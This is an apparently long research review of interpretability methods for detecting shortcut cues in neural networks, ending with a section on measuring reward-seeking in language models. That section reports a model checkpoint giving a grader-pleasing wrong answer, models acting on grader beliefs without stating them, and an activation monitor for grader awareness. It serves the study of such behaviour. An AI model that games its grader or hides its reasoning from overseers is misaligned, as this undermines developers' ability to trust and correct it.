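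Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy in harder conditions. They built data sets with two classes of 500 images each. In the "symmetric" sets, a misleading cue matched the class in 490 images of each class and contradicted it in the other 10. In the "asymmetric" sets, the cue was split 490 to 10 in one class and evenly in the other. They then used SpRAy to sort the images of each class by the value of the cue.

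| Data set and misleading cue | Images SpRAy put in the groups of 10 | Correctly placed |
|---|---|---|
| Squares, background brightness (symmetric) | 10 and 11 | 10 and 9 |
| Smiling faces, opacity of a watermark (symmetric) | 30 and 12 | 6 and 7 |
| Tissue samples, colour cast of a hospital (symmetric) | 11, in one class only | 8 |
| Tissue samples, colour cast of a hospital (asymmetric) | 11 | 9 |
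| Smiling faces (asymmetric) | no usable clusters | – |
| Blond hair, gender (both versions) | no usable clusters | – |

On the smiling faces, only 20% of the images in one supposed minority group belonged there. This is surprising because the horse classifier's tag was also a kind of watermark, although that tag was either present or absent, while every face had a watermark that varied continuously from faint to bold.

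Small groups are a problem for the algorithm. If SpRAy links each map to its 15 nearest neighbours, a map in a group of ten can have at most nine links within the group. At least six must lead outside it, which blurs the boundary between clusters.

Group size doesn't explain all the failures, however. In the asymmetric tissue samples, SpRAy placed 9 of 11 images correctly in the minority group, but in the class with two groups of 250, only 71% and 65% of the images in its two clusters belonged there. Random assignment would give about 50%. The colour cast is subtle and may have left too little trace in the maps.

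The results also depended heavily on human judgement. Standard clustering algorithms almost never gave usable groups, so Delzer and Bender drew the boundaries by hand on two-dimensional plots of the maps. For the simple Squares images, which show a small square on a plain background, an intermediate layer gave clearer groups than the second-to-last one. The harder sets usually needed a late layer. Delzer and Bender knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could reproduce their results.

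Some of the failures would have been useful to an investigator with no particular cue in mind, because they pointed to cues worth testing. SpRAy grouped the tissue samples by a black bar that happened to appear in only one class, and the pictures of blond and dark-haired people by background colour. Delzer and Bender counted these results as failures because they needed labels for the hospital and for gender.

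### Attributions, activations and prototypes

Clustering a layer's activations instead of its attributions also groups inputs by content that doesn't affect the model's output. Suppose the background-only bird model has a unit that detects sunsets but has no effect on the output. Photographs taken at sunset would form their own cluster of activations, even though the unit would score zero in an attribution map.

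Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, compared LRP relevances with activations on groups of eight similar ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat. They summarised each class by one typical vector, then assigned each new image to the class with the closest vector. Accuracy was 56% to 71% with LRP relevances, depending on the network, and 25% to 42% with activations, while guessing would give 12.5%. LRP computes relevance for a chosen class, so its vectors may already reflect which class the network was predicting, and this may explain part of the advantage.

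In another example of the limits of activations, Anders and colleagues added a small grey patch to 25% of the aeroplane pictures in a training set, then searched the network's activations for outliers. The search did barely better than chance at picking out the altered pictures. It worked perfectly when they put the patch on pictures of other things and labelled those "aeroplane". The patch was then the only reason to answer "aeroplane", whereas the first network could also use the aeroplane itself. However, the first network may have made little use of the patch, so the comparison doesn't settle how well activations reveal a proxy.

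Dreyer and colleagues' own method, prototypical concept-based explanation (PCX), replaces pixels with neurons. For each image, it computes a vector ν that lists the relevance of every neuron in one layer. It then fits a mixture of Gaussian (bell-shaped) distributions to the vectors of a class:

p(ν) = Σ_i λ_i N(ν; μ_i, Σ_i).

Each Gaussian N is a cluster with centre μ_i, spread Σ_i and share λ_i of the class. The centre serves as a prototype, a typical way of reaching the answer. Subtracting it from a new image's vector shows which neurons contributed more or less than usual. In one image of a flamingo, neurons for water contributed more than usual and neurons for red contributed less.

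PCX should be less likely than SpRAy to split one cue into two clusters by position, because neurons can respond to the same content wherever it appears. It can also reveal additive use, since a prototype lists every concept that contributes. When Dreyer and colleagues fitted one prototype to "carton", the Chinese watermark was its most relevant concept. A search for unusual predictions would have missed this, because relying on the watermark was normal for the class. The unusual predictions included a group of images of cats sitting in cartons, where cat features raised the carton score. When the researchers fitted more prototypes, this group got its own.

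Using more prototypes described the data better, but the prototypes were less stable when the researchers changed the training images. The method also needs enough images to estimate each cluster's spread, so it is of little use for groups of ten images.

### Larger models and language

SpRAy's cell-by-cell comparison doesn't suit text, because the third word of one passage needn't correspond to the third word of another. Investigators therefore need to describe each prediction using the model's internal features or weights.

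A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a larger dictionary. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a nearly automatic procedure that uses these features. The procedure first clusters passages of text by the activations, gradients, or both that they produce in Pythia-70M, a small language model. It then traces which features produced the model's predictions in each cluster. The procedure yielded thousands of clusters, including some that involve continuing a sequence or repeating an earlier pattern. *Sparse Feature Circuits* describes how to evaluate these clusters as an open problem.

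An investigator looking for proxies would apply this procedure to a single target. For a model that flags messages from angry customers, they would first collect the flagged messages and compute how much each feature contributed to each decision. The decisions in one cluster might depend on insults and those in another on capital letters.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) uses a small sparse autoencoder as a clustering method. The dictionary size sets how many kinds of reasoning the method can find, and a second setting limits how many can be active in one sentence. Unlike SpRAy, the method can put a sentence in several clusters at once, which suits a model that combines cues. But it clusters activations, so a cluster may reflect what a sentence is about rather than what determined the model's next step. The researchers also have to assume the number of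 mechanisms beforehand.

Sparse autoencoders may not always be necessary. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) searches directly for groups of neurons that support recurring behaviours. It cites other 2026 work on subject-verb agreement in language models, in which circuits of neurons were about as sparse and faithful as circuits of autoencoder features.

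Another approach groups predictions by their gradients, which measure how a small change to each of the model's weights would affect its error. Michaud and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, reasoned that predictions that use the same part of a network should have similar gradients. They took 10,000 tokens that a language model with 19 million parameters had predicted correctly with at least 90% confidence, and divided them into 400 clusters by the angles between their gradients. Many clusters were coherent. In one, the model had to continue a series of numbers, although the correct tokens differed. In most clusters, however, the correct token was always the same.

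The method assumes that each prediction depends on one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". As models got larger, the error on most tokens fell at several model sizes rather than at just one, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction. If so, this method too can miss proxies that a model adds together to make a single prediction. It also needs a lot of memory, since 10,000 gradients for even this small model contain 190 billion numbers.

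Gradients can also be large for a weight that the model doesn't use, which makes them less reliable for finding proxies. In the two-cue model, changing the weight on b affects the score by the same amount whether that weight is 1 or 0. The gradients of 2a + b and 3a therefore point in the same direction on every ordinary photograph. The problem is smaller in a deep network, where ignoring a feature in later layers also removes the gradients of the earlier weights that compute it.

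Investigators can also group examples by how the model's error on them changes during training. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites recent evidence that splitting a language model's error by groups of examples shows sudden improvements that aren't visible in the average. If a model learned one proxy early and another late, examples that need the second might improve together, but harder examples might also improve together.

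### Checking the clusters

A cluster should survive small changes to the data. Dreyer and colleagues fitted prototypes to ten different subsets of their images, matched them across subsets and measured their similarity. LRP prototypes had an average similarity of 91% to 96%, depending on the network. Prototypes made from the strongest activations scored 99% but were much worse at telling similar classes apart, so a stable cluster can still be uninformative. A very small cluster is likely to fail this test even if it is real, because a random half of a class contains only about five members of a group of ten, which may be too few to form a cluster.

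The investigator should also vary the settings. Lapuschkin and colleagues got similar results when they shrank the maps to grids of 5 by 5, 10 by 10 or 50 by 50 cells. Changing the attribution method is a stronger test only if the methods really differ. In two of Dreyer and colleagues' three networks, LRP gave almost the same results as multiplying each activation by its gradient, because the two calculations are nearly equivalent in networks of that type. Covering parts of the image and measuring the drop in the score would be a more independent comparison.

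The most informative check is to run the same analysis on a model known to use only one cue. For Coloured MNIST, an investigator could train a network on digits with random colours, so that colour doesn't predict the digit, and cluster its maps for the original red and white zeros. If two clusters still appear, then finding two clusters in the first network's maps doesn't show that it relied on colour.

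Two clusters can reflect two values of a single cue rather than two strategies, as they did for Delzer and Bender's symmetric Squares network. Its accuracy averaged 51.1% across the four combinations of class and background, and was 1.8% on the worst. Apart from exceptions it had memorised in training, it therefore judged almost entirely by the brightness of the background. SpRAy still divided each class into two clean clusters, one with bright backgrounds and one with dark. Counting these as two strategies would have credited the network with a second proxy that it barely used.

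## Intervening on the network to confirm which cues it uses

Clusters and visualisations suggest which cues a network uses, but they can't confirm it, because a network can encode a cue without using it. A network encodes a cue if someone could work out the cue's value from its activations. To test whether the network also uses the cue, an investigator can change those activations, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the output changes.

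Suppose the last hidden layer of the bird-sorting model holds both the background a and the bill b, and the final layer adds them with weights to get the score. With weights of 3 and 0, the score is 3a. An investigator could read the bill's shape perfectly from the hidden layer, even though the bill has no effect on the answer. If the weights were 2 and 1 instead, the hidden layer would be the same, but the network would use both cues.

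### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that networks that depend heavily on a shortcut have often also learned a good deal about the target. They trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in 50%, 95% or 100% of pictures, then tested them on birds against ordinary backgrounds and against plain grey.

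| Matching backgrounds in training | Worst combination of bird and background | Worst bird type on grey |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |

The network in the last row was trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background, and it usually misclassified such pictures. Yet it recognised birds on a grey background almost as well as the network trained on balanced data. Its final layer had not been retrained, so the network could already use the bird, but the background had been outweighing it. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that the score for a whole picture was close to the sum of the scores for its background alone and its bird alone, which is good evidence that the network adds the two cues together. However, some of its ability to recognise birds probably came from earlier training on ImageNet.

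They ran a harder test without that earlier training, using dominoes pictures like Pagliardini and colleagues' pictures. Each one joins a handwritten 0 or 1 to a second image. When the digit always matched the label in training, the networks scored 0% on the worst combination of digit and second image. The researchers then replaced the last layer and trained only the new one, on pictures in which the digit was uninformative. The new layer identified the second image with high accuracy when it was another digit or a piece of clothing, but not when it was a car or a truck. When the digit didn't match the label in just 1% of the original training pictures, the network encoded cars and trucks well too.

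This second result concerns what the original network encodes. It doesn't show that the network gave the second image any weight, because replacing the last layer produces a different model. Testing the original network with the digit blacked out may not settle the matter either. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that a black square may look more like a 1 than a 0, because a 1 has fewer white pixels, so the edit could supply a misleading digit instead of removing one.

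Replacing the last layer also repairs the model with little compute. On Waterbirds, it raised accuracy on the worst combination from 74.9% to 92.9%. On photographs of faces, where the task was to recognise blond hair and gender was the misleading cue, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Average accuracy fell by about four points in both cases, as expected when a model stops using a cue that usually helps.

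A network's preference for one cue can arise in layers that last-layer retraining doesn't change. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with random textures, and the share of its answers that matched shape rather than texture on Geirhos and colleagues' conflict images rose from 21.4% to 34.0%. Training the whole network on such pictures gave 81.4%. Much of the preference for texture must therefore arise in earlier layers.

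### Searching for shortcuts without labelling them

Retraining the last layer in this way requires labels for the misleading cue. *ShortcutProbe* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2025) describes a method that needs only the ordinary class labels. For each class, the method collects inputs that the network correctly assigns to that class and inputs that it wrongly assigns to it. A feature is a candidate shortcut if both groups share it and it alone leads the last layer to predict that class.

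The method learns K directions in the last hidden layer. If these directions are the columns of a matrix A, the projection of an activation vector v is

A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀv,

which keeps the part of v that lies along the directions and discards the rest. Training adjusts the directions until the projections alone produce the network's original answers, while keeping the projections close to the full vectors.

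In the additive bird model, a duck on a lawn has the hidden activations (−1, 1), and a sparrow on a lawn has (−1, −1). The model calls both land birds, which is wrong for the duck. Projecting either vector onto the background direction gives (−1, 0), with a score of −2, so neither answer changes. Projecting the duck's vector onto the bill direction gives (0, 1) and changes its answer to "water bird", so only the background direction reproduces both original answers.

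Zheng and colleagues then retrain the last layer to do well on the full vectors and badly on the projections. Worst-group accuracy rose from 45.6% to 83.4% for hair colour, and from 22.0% to 75.0% on a set of chest X-rays where race and gender were the misleading attributes. Kirichenko and colleagues' method, limited to class labels for this comparison, reached 72.2% and 72.7% respectively.

These gains don't establish that the directions represent the shortcuts. In a test on the X-rays, random directions helped too. A misclassified input may also resemble the wrong class in ways relevant to the target, in which case the method would pick up features of the target itself. The number of directions, K, is also not a count of the proxies. The method worked best on the X-rays with six directions, and the data contain six combinations of race and gender, but a network could encode three racial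 categories and two genders with only three directions. An investigator should treat each direction as a candidate and test it by changing the activations along it.

### Single and joint ablation

The procedure for testing two cues is as follows:

1. Find the components that carry each cue. A pair of pictures that differ only in background should produce different activations in the background components and nearly the same activations in the bill components.
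2. Replace the activations of one cue's components, and measure the change in the score on both conflict inputs and ordinary inputs.
3. Do the same to an equal number of randomly chosen components, to check that the effect doesn't come from general damage.
4. Replace the components for both cues together.
5. Calculate the interaction, which is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects, just as for edits to the input.

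Suppose a network gets 95% of ordinary pictures right and would get 50% by guessing. The table shows how many points of accuracy the network might lose from each ablation.

| Arrangement | Without A | Without B | Without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | 15 | 30 | 45 | 0 |
| Redundant | 0 | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| A feeds into B | 45 | 45 | 45 | −45 |

If the network uses the two cues redundantly, an investigator who ran only the single ablations would conclude that it uses neither. The joint ablation shows that it needs at least one of them. In the last row, the two components form a chain, so ablating either one has the same effect as ablating both. Real accuracy figures are rarely this clear-cut, and scores are again a safer basis for measuring the interaction.

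Conflict inputs can reveal redundancy even without a joint ablation. Removing the background component from the redundant bird model doesn't change its answer on an ordinary picture. On a picture of a duck on a lawn, removing that component changes the answer from "land bird" to "water bird", because the model then relies on the bill.

Whether this works depends on what replaces the original activation. Common choices are zero, the component's average over many inputs, or its activation on another input, which is called *resampling*. Zero can put later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Resampling avoids that, but it never makes the cue look absent. If the background activation comes from another photograph, the redundant model follows the new background, and the test doesn't reveal that it can also use the bill. Resampling is therefore a good way to measure reliance on the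 main cue but a poor way to find a backup.

### Redirecting the maze-solving agent

Mini and colleagues applied several of these steps to their maze-solving agent, which sometimes goes to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner. The network has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers. In training, the cheese could be anywhere in a five-by-five region at the corner, so going to the corner didn't guarantee a reward. This may be why the agent learned about both the cheese and the corner.

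The agent was less likely to choose the cheese when the cheese was far from the corner or many steps from the square where the two routes parted. The straight-line distance from that square to the cheese also seemed to matter. This distance doesn't affect how quickly the agent can reach the cheese, since the walls determine the route, so Mini and colleagues suggest that visible cheese nearby attracts the agent.

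"Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network" looked for the cheese's location in a layer about halfway through the network. The layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations. By eye, the researchers found 11 channels with high activations where the cheese was. They tested these channels by replacing their activations with ones from other mazes. This changed the agent's most likely move at the point where the routes split in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore influence the agent mostly through the cheese's location, although the 11% suggests that they carry some other information too.

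Randomly chosen channels provided a control. Over all the open squares in 30 mazes, resampling the cheese channels changed the probabilities of the agent's moves by 1.26% on average when the cheese's location was random and by 0.88% when it was the same. Resampling 11 random channels changed them by 0.54% and 0.60% respectively, so the cheese's location made little difference for those channels. The averages are small partly because they include many squares where the agent has no real choice.

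Mini and colleagues could also redirect the agent by setting one of the layer's 32,768 activations, in one of the channels, to +5.5. The agent often ignored the real cheese and went to the place in the maze corresponding to that activation, though places far from the usual route to the corner were harder to target.

To measure this, the researchers removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to it. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, the mean was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. For a path of ten moves, those averages would correspond to a 1.3% and a 2.6% chance of following the direct path all the way. Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find.

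They then manipulated the two goals separately. They computed a "cheese vector" by subtracting the network's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese. They computed a "top-right vector" by comparing activations for a maze with those for a version in which the agent could get further into the top-right corner. Subtracting the cheese vector made the agent much less likely to head for the cheese, and it usually behaved as if the cheese were invisible. Adding the top-right vector made it more likely to head for the corner. Doing both at once produced both effects.

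This is strong evidence that the cheese and the corner each influence the agent, and that these influences are at least partly separate. It doesn't show whether the agent adds the two attractions together or switches between two goals. The combined result fits addition, but simple addition also predicts that adding the cheese vector would make the agent favour the cheese more and that subtracting the top-right vector would make it favour the corner less, and neither happened. An experimenter could strengthen the cheese signal in small steps and plot the agent's preference at the point where the routes split. A steady change would suggest addition, while a sudden jump would suggest switching.

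### Mechanisms that share components

The procedure assumes that each cue has its own components. Bhaskar, Friedman and Chen (2024), in *The Heuristic Core*, found a case where this is false. They fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, the same task McCoy and colleagues used, where word overlap is an easy proxy to learn. They then removed as many components as they could while keeping the outputs close to the full model's, and repeated this with 12 random seeds.

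With half the components removed, all 12 reduced networks stayed within about 3 points of the full model on ordinary sentences but differed greatly on sentences where overlap misleads. One network scored 41.4% when the second sentence swapped subject and object, and 18.0% on sentences such as "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which doesn't imply that the actor ran. Another scored 19.5% on the first type and 50.2% on the second. With 70% of the components removed, the networks relied almost entirely on overlap but still got about 75% of ordinary sentences right.

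Bhaskar and colleagues found evidence against the idea that BERT contained rival networks, one that used overlap and others that used grammar. The same nine attention heads appeared in every reduced network, whereas rival networks should have had different components. The number of components needed to match the model on misleading sentences rose steeply as the model learned to handle them, but with rival networks it should have fallen once a better solution replaced the others. Four of the nine heads link words that occur in both sentences, as a detector of overlap would.

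Removing these heads didn't stop the model from relying on overlap, and for three of them, removal increased that reliance. The table compares the points lost from removing those three heads individually and together.

| Type of misleading sentence | Accuracy of full model | Sum of single losses | Joint loss | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 86.7% | 75.8 | 83.1 | 7.3 |
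| Added phrase ("by the manager") | 73.5% | 59.9 | 62.4 | 2.5 |
| Clause after "if" | 33.0% | 21.1 | 12.9 | −8.2 |
| Clause after a verb such as "believed" | 33.4% | 40.9 | 28.7 | −12.2 |

Only the first two rows show the "superadditive" losses that Bhaskar and colleagues describe, and the interactions there are small for tests of 1,000 sentence pairs. In the last row, the individual losses add up to more than the model could lose in total, so the interaction had to be negative.

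Their main conclusion doesn't depend on the interaction. The 83-point loss from removing three heads shows that the better solution needs the heads that detect overlap. Other heads apparently use the information about repeated words to determine whether the order matters. An investigator who finds a proxy's component therefore can't assume that removing it will leave the target's mechanism intact. Three of the remaining six core heads did have the effect expected of a proxy. Removing any one of them raised accuracy on the "if" sentences, in one case from 33.0% to 41.1%.

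### When a stated fact contradicts a recalled one

A prompt can also conflict with what a language model learned in training. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 small on 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model could copy "Google" or recall "Apple". It ranked the copied word above the recalled one in 96% of cases.

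Two attention heads accounted for most of the suppression of the stated word. Both attend to "Google" in the prompt and make "Apple" more likely mainly by lowering the score of "Google". Removing both heads cut the share of facts recalled from 4.13% to 0.65%. Multiplying their attention to the stated word by five raised the share from 4% to 50%. In the larger Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%.

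The result shows that the recalled fact was competing even when it lost. If the model had only been copying, suppressing "Google" would have produced an arbitrary word, but in half the cases it produced "Apple". The 96% figure is less reliable. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* that GPT-2 put the true answer first for only 5,179 of the 10,000 facts when nothing contradicted them. For many of the other facts, the stated word may have won because the model didn't know the fact well.

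After removing the faulty prompts, Dotsinski and colleagues confirmed the main findings about the heads in both models, but the findings were less general than they had seemed. In Llama 3.1 8B, one head strongly favoured the stated word, but support for the recalled fact was spread over many heads. Changing the two GPT-2 heads did not work for topics that were rare in the original prompts, more than half of which concerned vehicles or computers and electronics. Turning the second sentence into a question reduced the score of the stated word, probably because the model could no longer simply complete a repeated sentence. A component that controls a cue in one kind of prompt may therefore have little influence over it in another, so an investigator has to repeat the ablation across contexts.

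### Parallel copies and self-repair

A network can hold several versions of one mechanism without using them equally. In one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues trained, the representation of the numbers clearly showed three extra circles besides the three main ones. The Pizza algorithm works poorly on numbers that lie nearly opposite each other on a main circle. Those numbers lay close together on an extra circle, so the extra circles could have corrected the errors. But the extra circles alone got only 16.7% of sums right, and Zhong and colleagues concluded that they contributed little to the final answers. Counting mechanisms by looking at the representation would therefore have given too high a number. Zhong and colleagues suggest that the extra circles formed early in training and that the network later came to depend on them less.

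Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is, because the rest of the network may compensate. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), McGrath and colleagues removed single attention layers from a language model and found that later layers often partly compensated for the removal. Some later attention layers contributed more to the original answer, and some late layers that normally lower the leading answer's score lowered it less.

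Suppose a component adds 3 to the score of the right answer, but removing it lowers the score by only 1 because later components restore the other 2. The investigator can check this by repeating the ablation while holding the later components at their original activations, which should lower the score by the full 3. The drop of 1 is still the right number for predicting what the model will do without the component, but the drop of 3 is better for judging how much the component normally contributes.

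Self-repair doesn't imply that the model has a second proxy, because the repair may use the same cue. Conflict inputs can distinguish the two cases. If the investigator removes a background component and the model still follows the background, another component must be carrying the same cue. If the model starts to follow the bill, it has also learned the bill as a backup cue.

### Removing an unwanted cue from a language model

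If an investigator has identified a proxy's components correctly, removing them should shift the model's behaviour towards the target. Marks and colleagues tried this in *Sparse Feature Circuits*. They trained a classifier on Pythia-70M's activations to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. On a balanced test set, its answers matched profession 61.9% of the time and gender 87.4%.

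The researchers used sparse autoencoders to find the features that influenced the classifier's answers. A person then inspected these features and removed those that seemed related to gender. After that, the classifier's answers matched profession 88.5% of the time and gender 54.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected from a classifier that ignores gender. Retraining the classifier without those features raised the match with profession to 93.1%, about the same as for a classifier trained on balanced data.

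If the four combinations of profession and gender were equally common in the test, these figures also give the dominance of gender. Before the intervention, the classifier followed gender in about 76% of the biographies where the two cues disagreed. Removing the features reduced this to about 16%, and retraining reduced it to 9%. The first reduction is more informative for diagnosis because it involved no new training. The classifier must already have learned to use evidence about profession, but gender outweighed it, much as the background outweighed the bird in Kirichenko and colleagues' networks.

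The method found the proxy without conflict inputs, which is useful when such inputs are hard to obtain. However, a person had to decide which features were irrelevant. That is easy for gender in this task but would be harder for a partly relevant feature, such as the name of a university department.

An investigator can also block a cue during training. In *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, published in 2025, Casademunt and colleagues look for directions in a model's activations that represent unwanted concepts, using either principal component analysis or sparse autoencoders. While they fine-tune the model, they replace each activation vector h with

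h − (h · v)v,

where v is an unwanted direction of length 1. This removes the part of h that lies along v. In the bird model, removing the background direction turns (a, b) into (0, b). Training then can't reduce the error by changing the weight on the background, so it has to use the bill. After training, the researchers stop removing the direction and run the model normally.

Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Blocking certain concepts during fine-tuning made such answers about ten times rarer, without changing the training data or making the models worse at the task they were trained on. This is good evidence that the blocked concepts affected what the models learned, but weaker evidence that a model fine-tuned without the blocking uses them, because that is a different model. To test that, the investigator would have to remove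 the concepts from the ordinary model after training.

### When several circuits explain the same behaviour

Even when an ablation succeeds, more than one explanation may fit the result, as Méloux and colleagues argued in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025). They exhaustively searched the possible explanations of small networks trained on simple logical functions. Many different circuits, meaning subsets of a network's components, reproduced the behaviour of the same network, and one circuit could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also pass the same tests of whether they matched the network's internal causes and effects.

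The problem also occurs in larger networks. Bhaskar and colleagues reduced BERT to 12 different circuits that explain its accuracy on ordinary sentences about equally well. A researcher who had found only one of them might have described it as the way BERT does the task. The misleading sentences helped reveal this because the circuits gave different answers on them, and none of the smaller circuits handled those sentences as well as the full model.

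The disagreement over whether the Clock and the Pizza are one procedure is harder to resolve. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) argue that the Clock doesn't arise naturally. They took networks published by Zhong and colleagues, grouped the neurons that respond to the same circle, and analysed each group as a whole. In both the supposed Clock and the supposed Pizza, two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of the variation in a group's inputs, and the points formed the filled disc that Zhong and colleagues had associated with the Pizza.

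Zhong and colleagues' interventions still distinguish the two networks. When they left only one circle in place, the Pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, while the Clock network's accuracy didn't depend on the difference. A theory that both networks run the same algorithm has to explain this result.

An intervention shows how much replacing particular activations in a particular way changes the output on particular inputs. That is often enough to confirm that a network uses a proxy. If swapping the activations that track the cheese redirects the agent, then the agent uses the cheese's location, even if other channels track it too and nobody can identify the algorithm that turns the location into a move. Claims that a circuit is the only one, or that a network has exactly two mechanisms, need much more evidence. The investigator would have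 to show that the rest of the network can't produce the behaviour without the circuit, and that predictions based on rival circuits fail on new interventions.

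## Separating goals that look identical in language models

Mini and colleagues could separate the maze agent's two goals because the cheese and the corner can be in different places. Two goals that a language model might learn are harder to separate. During reinforcement learning, a *grader*, an automated process such as a set of unit tests or a second model, scores the model's outputs, and training reinforces those that score well. When the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that pursues what its developers intend acts the same as one that pursues whatever the grader rewards, and both score well. An investigator therefore can't distinguish them by collecting more tasks of this kind.

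In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call the second tendency *reward-seeking* and measure it by how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. Reward-seeking is a form of reliance whose cue is a belief instead of a property of the input. It can vary with context, so a model might seek the grader's approval in coding tasks and users' satisfaction in conversation.

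### Why prompts and written reasoning fall short

The obvious test, which sometimes works, is a prompt in which satisfying the grader conflicts with satisfying somebody else. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked for a random odd number but also contained what looked like stray metadata about a grader that rewarded even ones. A late checkpoint (a copy saved during training) of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 answered 4 to satisfy the grader.

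Such tests are unreliable, though. A model may not believe an implausible claim, for example that OpenAI's leadership insists on a particular way of writing loops. It may also suspect a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, a model sided with users and wrote that it did so because graders would reward this. A model that serves users for their own sake would have made the same choice.

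The model's written reasoning revealed this in that case, but a model can act on beliefs about its grader without writing them down. On tests designed to elicit reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So at least 7% of the transcripts must contain such an action without any written reasoning about graders. Højmark and colleagues also cite a monitor that reads the activations of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading.

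Written reasoning can also mislead when a model discusses its grader at length, because the model may then act without regard to what the grader rewards. To identify the goal behind the model's behavior, an investigator must know what the model would have done if it had believed something else.

### Teaching two copies opposite facts

*Contrastive synthetic document finetuning* changes the belief by training instead of by prompting. It works as follows:

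1. Choose a behaviour with two mutually exclusive forms, neither of which is correct. One of Højmark and colleagues' choices was whether a Python program builds a list with a one-line "comprehension" or a for-loop. The others were single or double quotation marks, and two ways of handling errors.
2. Choose an authority to set against the grader. They used the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control that should matter little, a fictional EU law.
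3. Describe a world in which the grader rewards comprehensions and the other authority prefers loops. Have a language model expand each half of the description into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers.
4. Fine-tune a copy of the model under study on all of these documents, which come to about 20 million tokens.
5. Fine-tune a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are the other way round.
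6. Give both copies the same coding tasks and count how often each uses comprehensions.

Let G be the grader, D the other authority, f the use of comprehensions and ¬f the use of loops. R is the rate of comprehensions in the copy trained on the stated preferences. The *grader gap* is

R(G_f, D_¬f) − R(G_¬f, D_f).

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 90% of programs and the second in 20%, the gap is 70 percentage points. A positive gap means the model follows the grader, and a negative gap means it follows the other authority.

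Højmark and colleagues mostly report the gap in log-odds, log(R/(1 − R)), instead of R, because a rate near 0% or 100% can't change much further in that direction. A rise from 1% to 5% multiplies the odds by about 5.2, while a rise from 50% to 54%, also 4 points, multiplies them by only about 1.2.

The documents describe what each authority prefers but never show a model complying, because a model that read such examples might simply imitate them. Anthropic had studied this possibility with documents about models exploiting their rewards.

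Training on the grader's preference alone would be simpler, but the result would be ambiguous. A model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may infer that users want them too, and write them to please users. Højmark and colleagues call this *belief transfer*, and it spoiled their early experiments. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that EU law favoured comprehensions. The model inferred that the leadership must endorse EU law and started writing comprehensions. Its behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever authority the documents described. When the documents state conflicting preferences for the grader and users, the model doesn't have to infer one from the other.

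### What the gap can and can't separate

The grader gap is a conflict test, and it has the limitation that conflict tests had in the bird-sorting model. Let g be +1 if the model has learned that the grader prefers comprehensions and −1 if it has learned that the grader prefers loops, and let d be the same for the developers. Suppose the log-odds of a comprehension are

c + w_G g + w_D d,

where c is the model's ordinary habit and the weights w_G and w_D are the pull of each authority. The first copy has g = 1 and d = −1, and the second has the reverse. Subtracting one from the other gives a gap of 2(w_G − w_D).

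Comparing two copies has the advantage that the habit c cancels out, but the gap depends only on the difference between the weights. The gap is 2 for a model with weights of 2 and 1, which responds to both authorities, and also for one with weights of 1 and 0, which responds only to the grader. A gap of zero could mean that the model responds to neither or to both equally. Two more copies, trained on documents in which the grader and the developers agree, would give a gap of 2(w_G + w_D). If the model adds the two influences, the investigator could then calculate each weight.

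Fine-tuning, like retraining, produces a new model, so Højmark and colleagues have to assume that the documents change only the intended beliefs. They acknowledge that they did not broadly compare the models on unrelated tasks before and after fine-tuning.

### Tests on models with known goals

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they placed the model in a simulated workplace where these parties had conflicting preferences and told it to serve one of them. They kept the runs in which it did, rewrote its reasoning to remove the instruction, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

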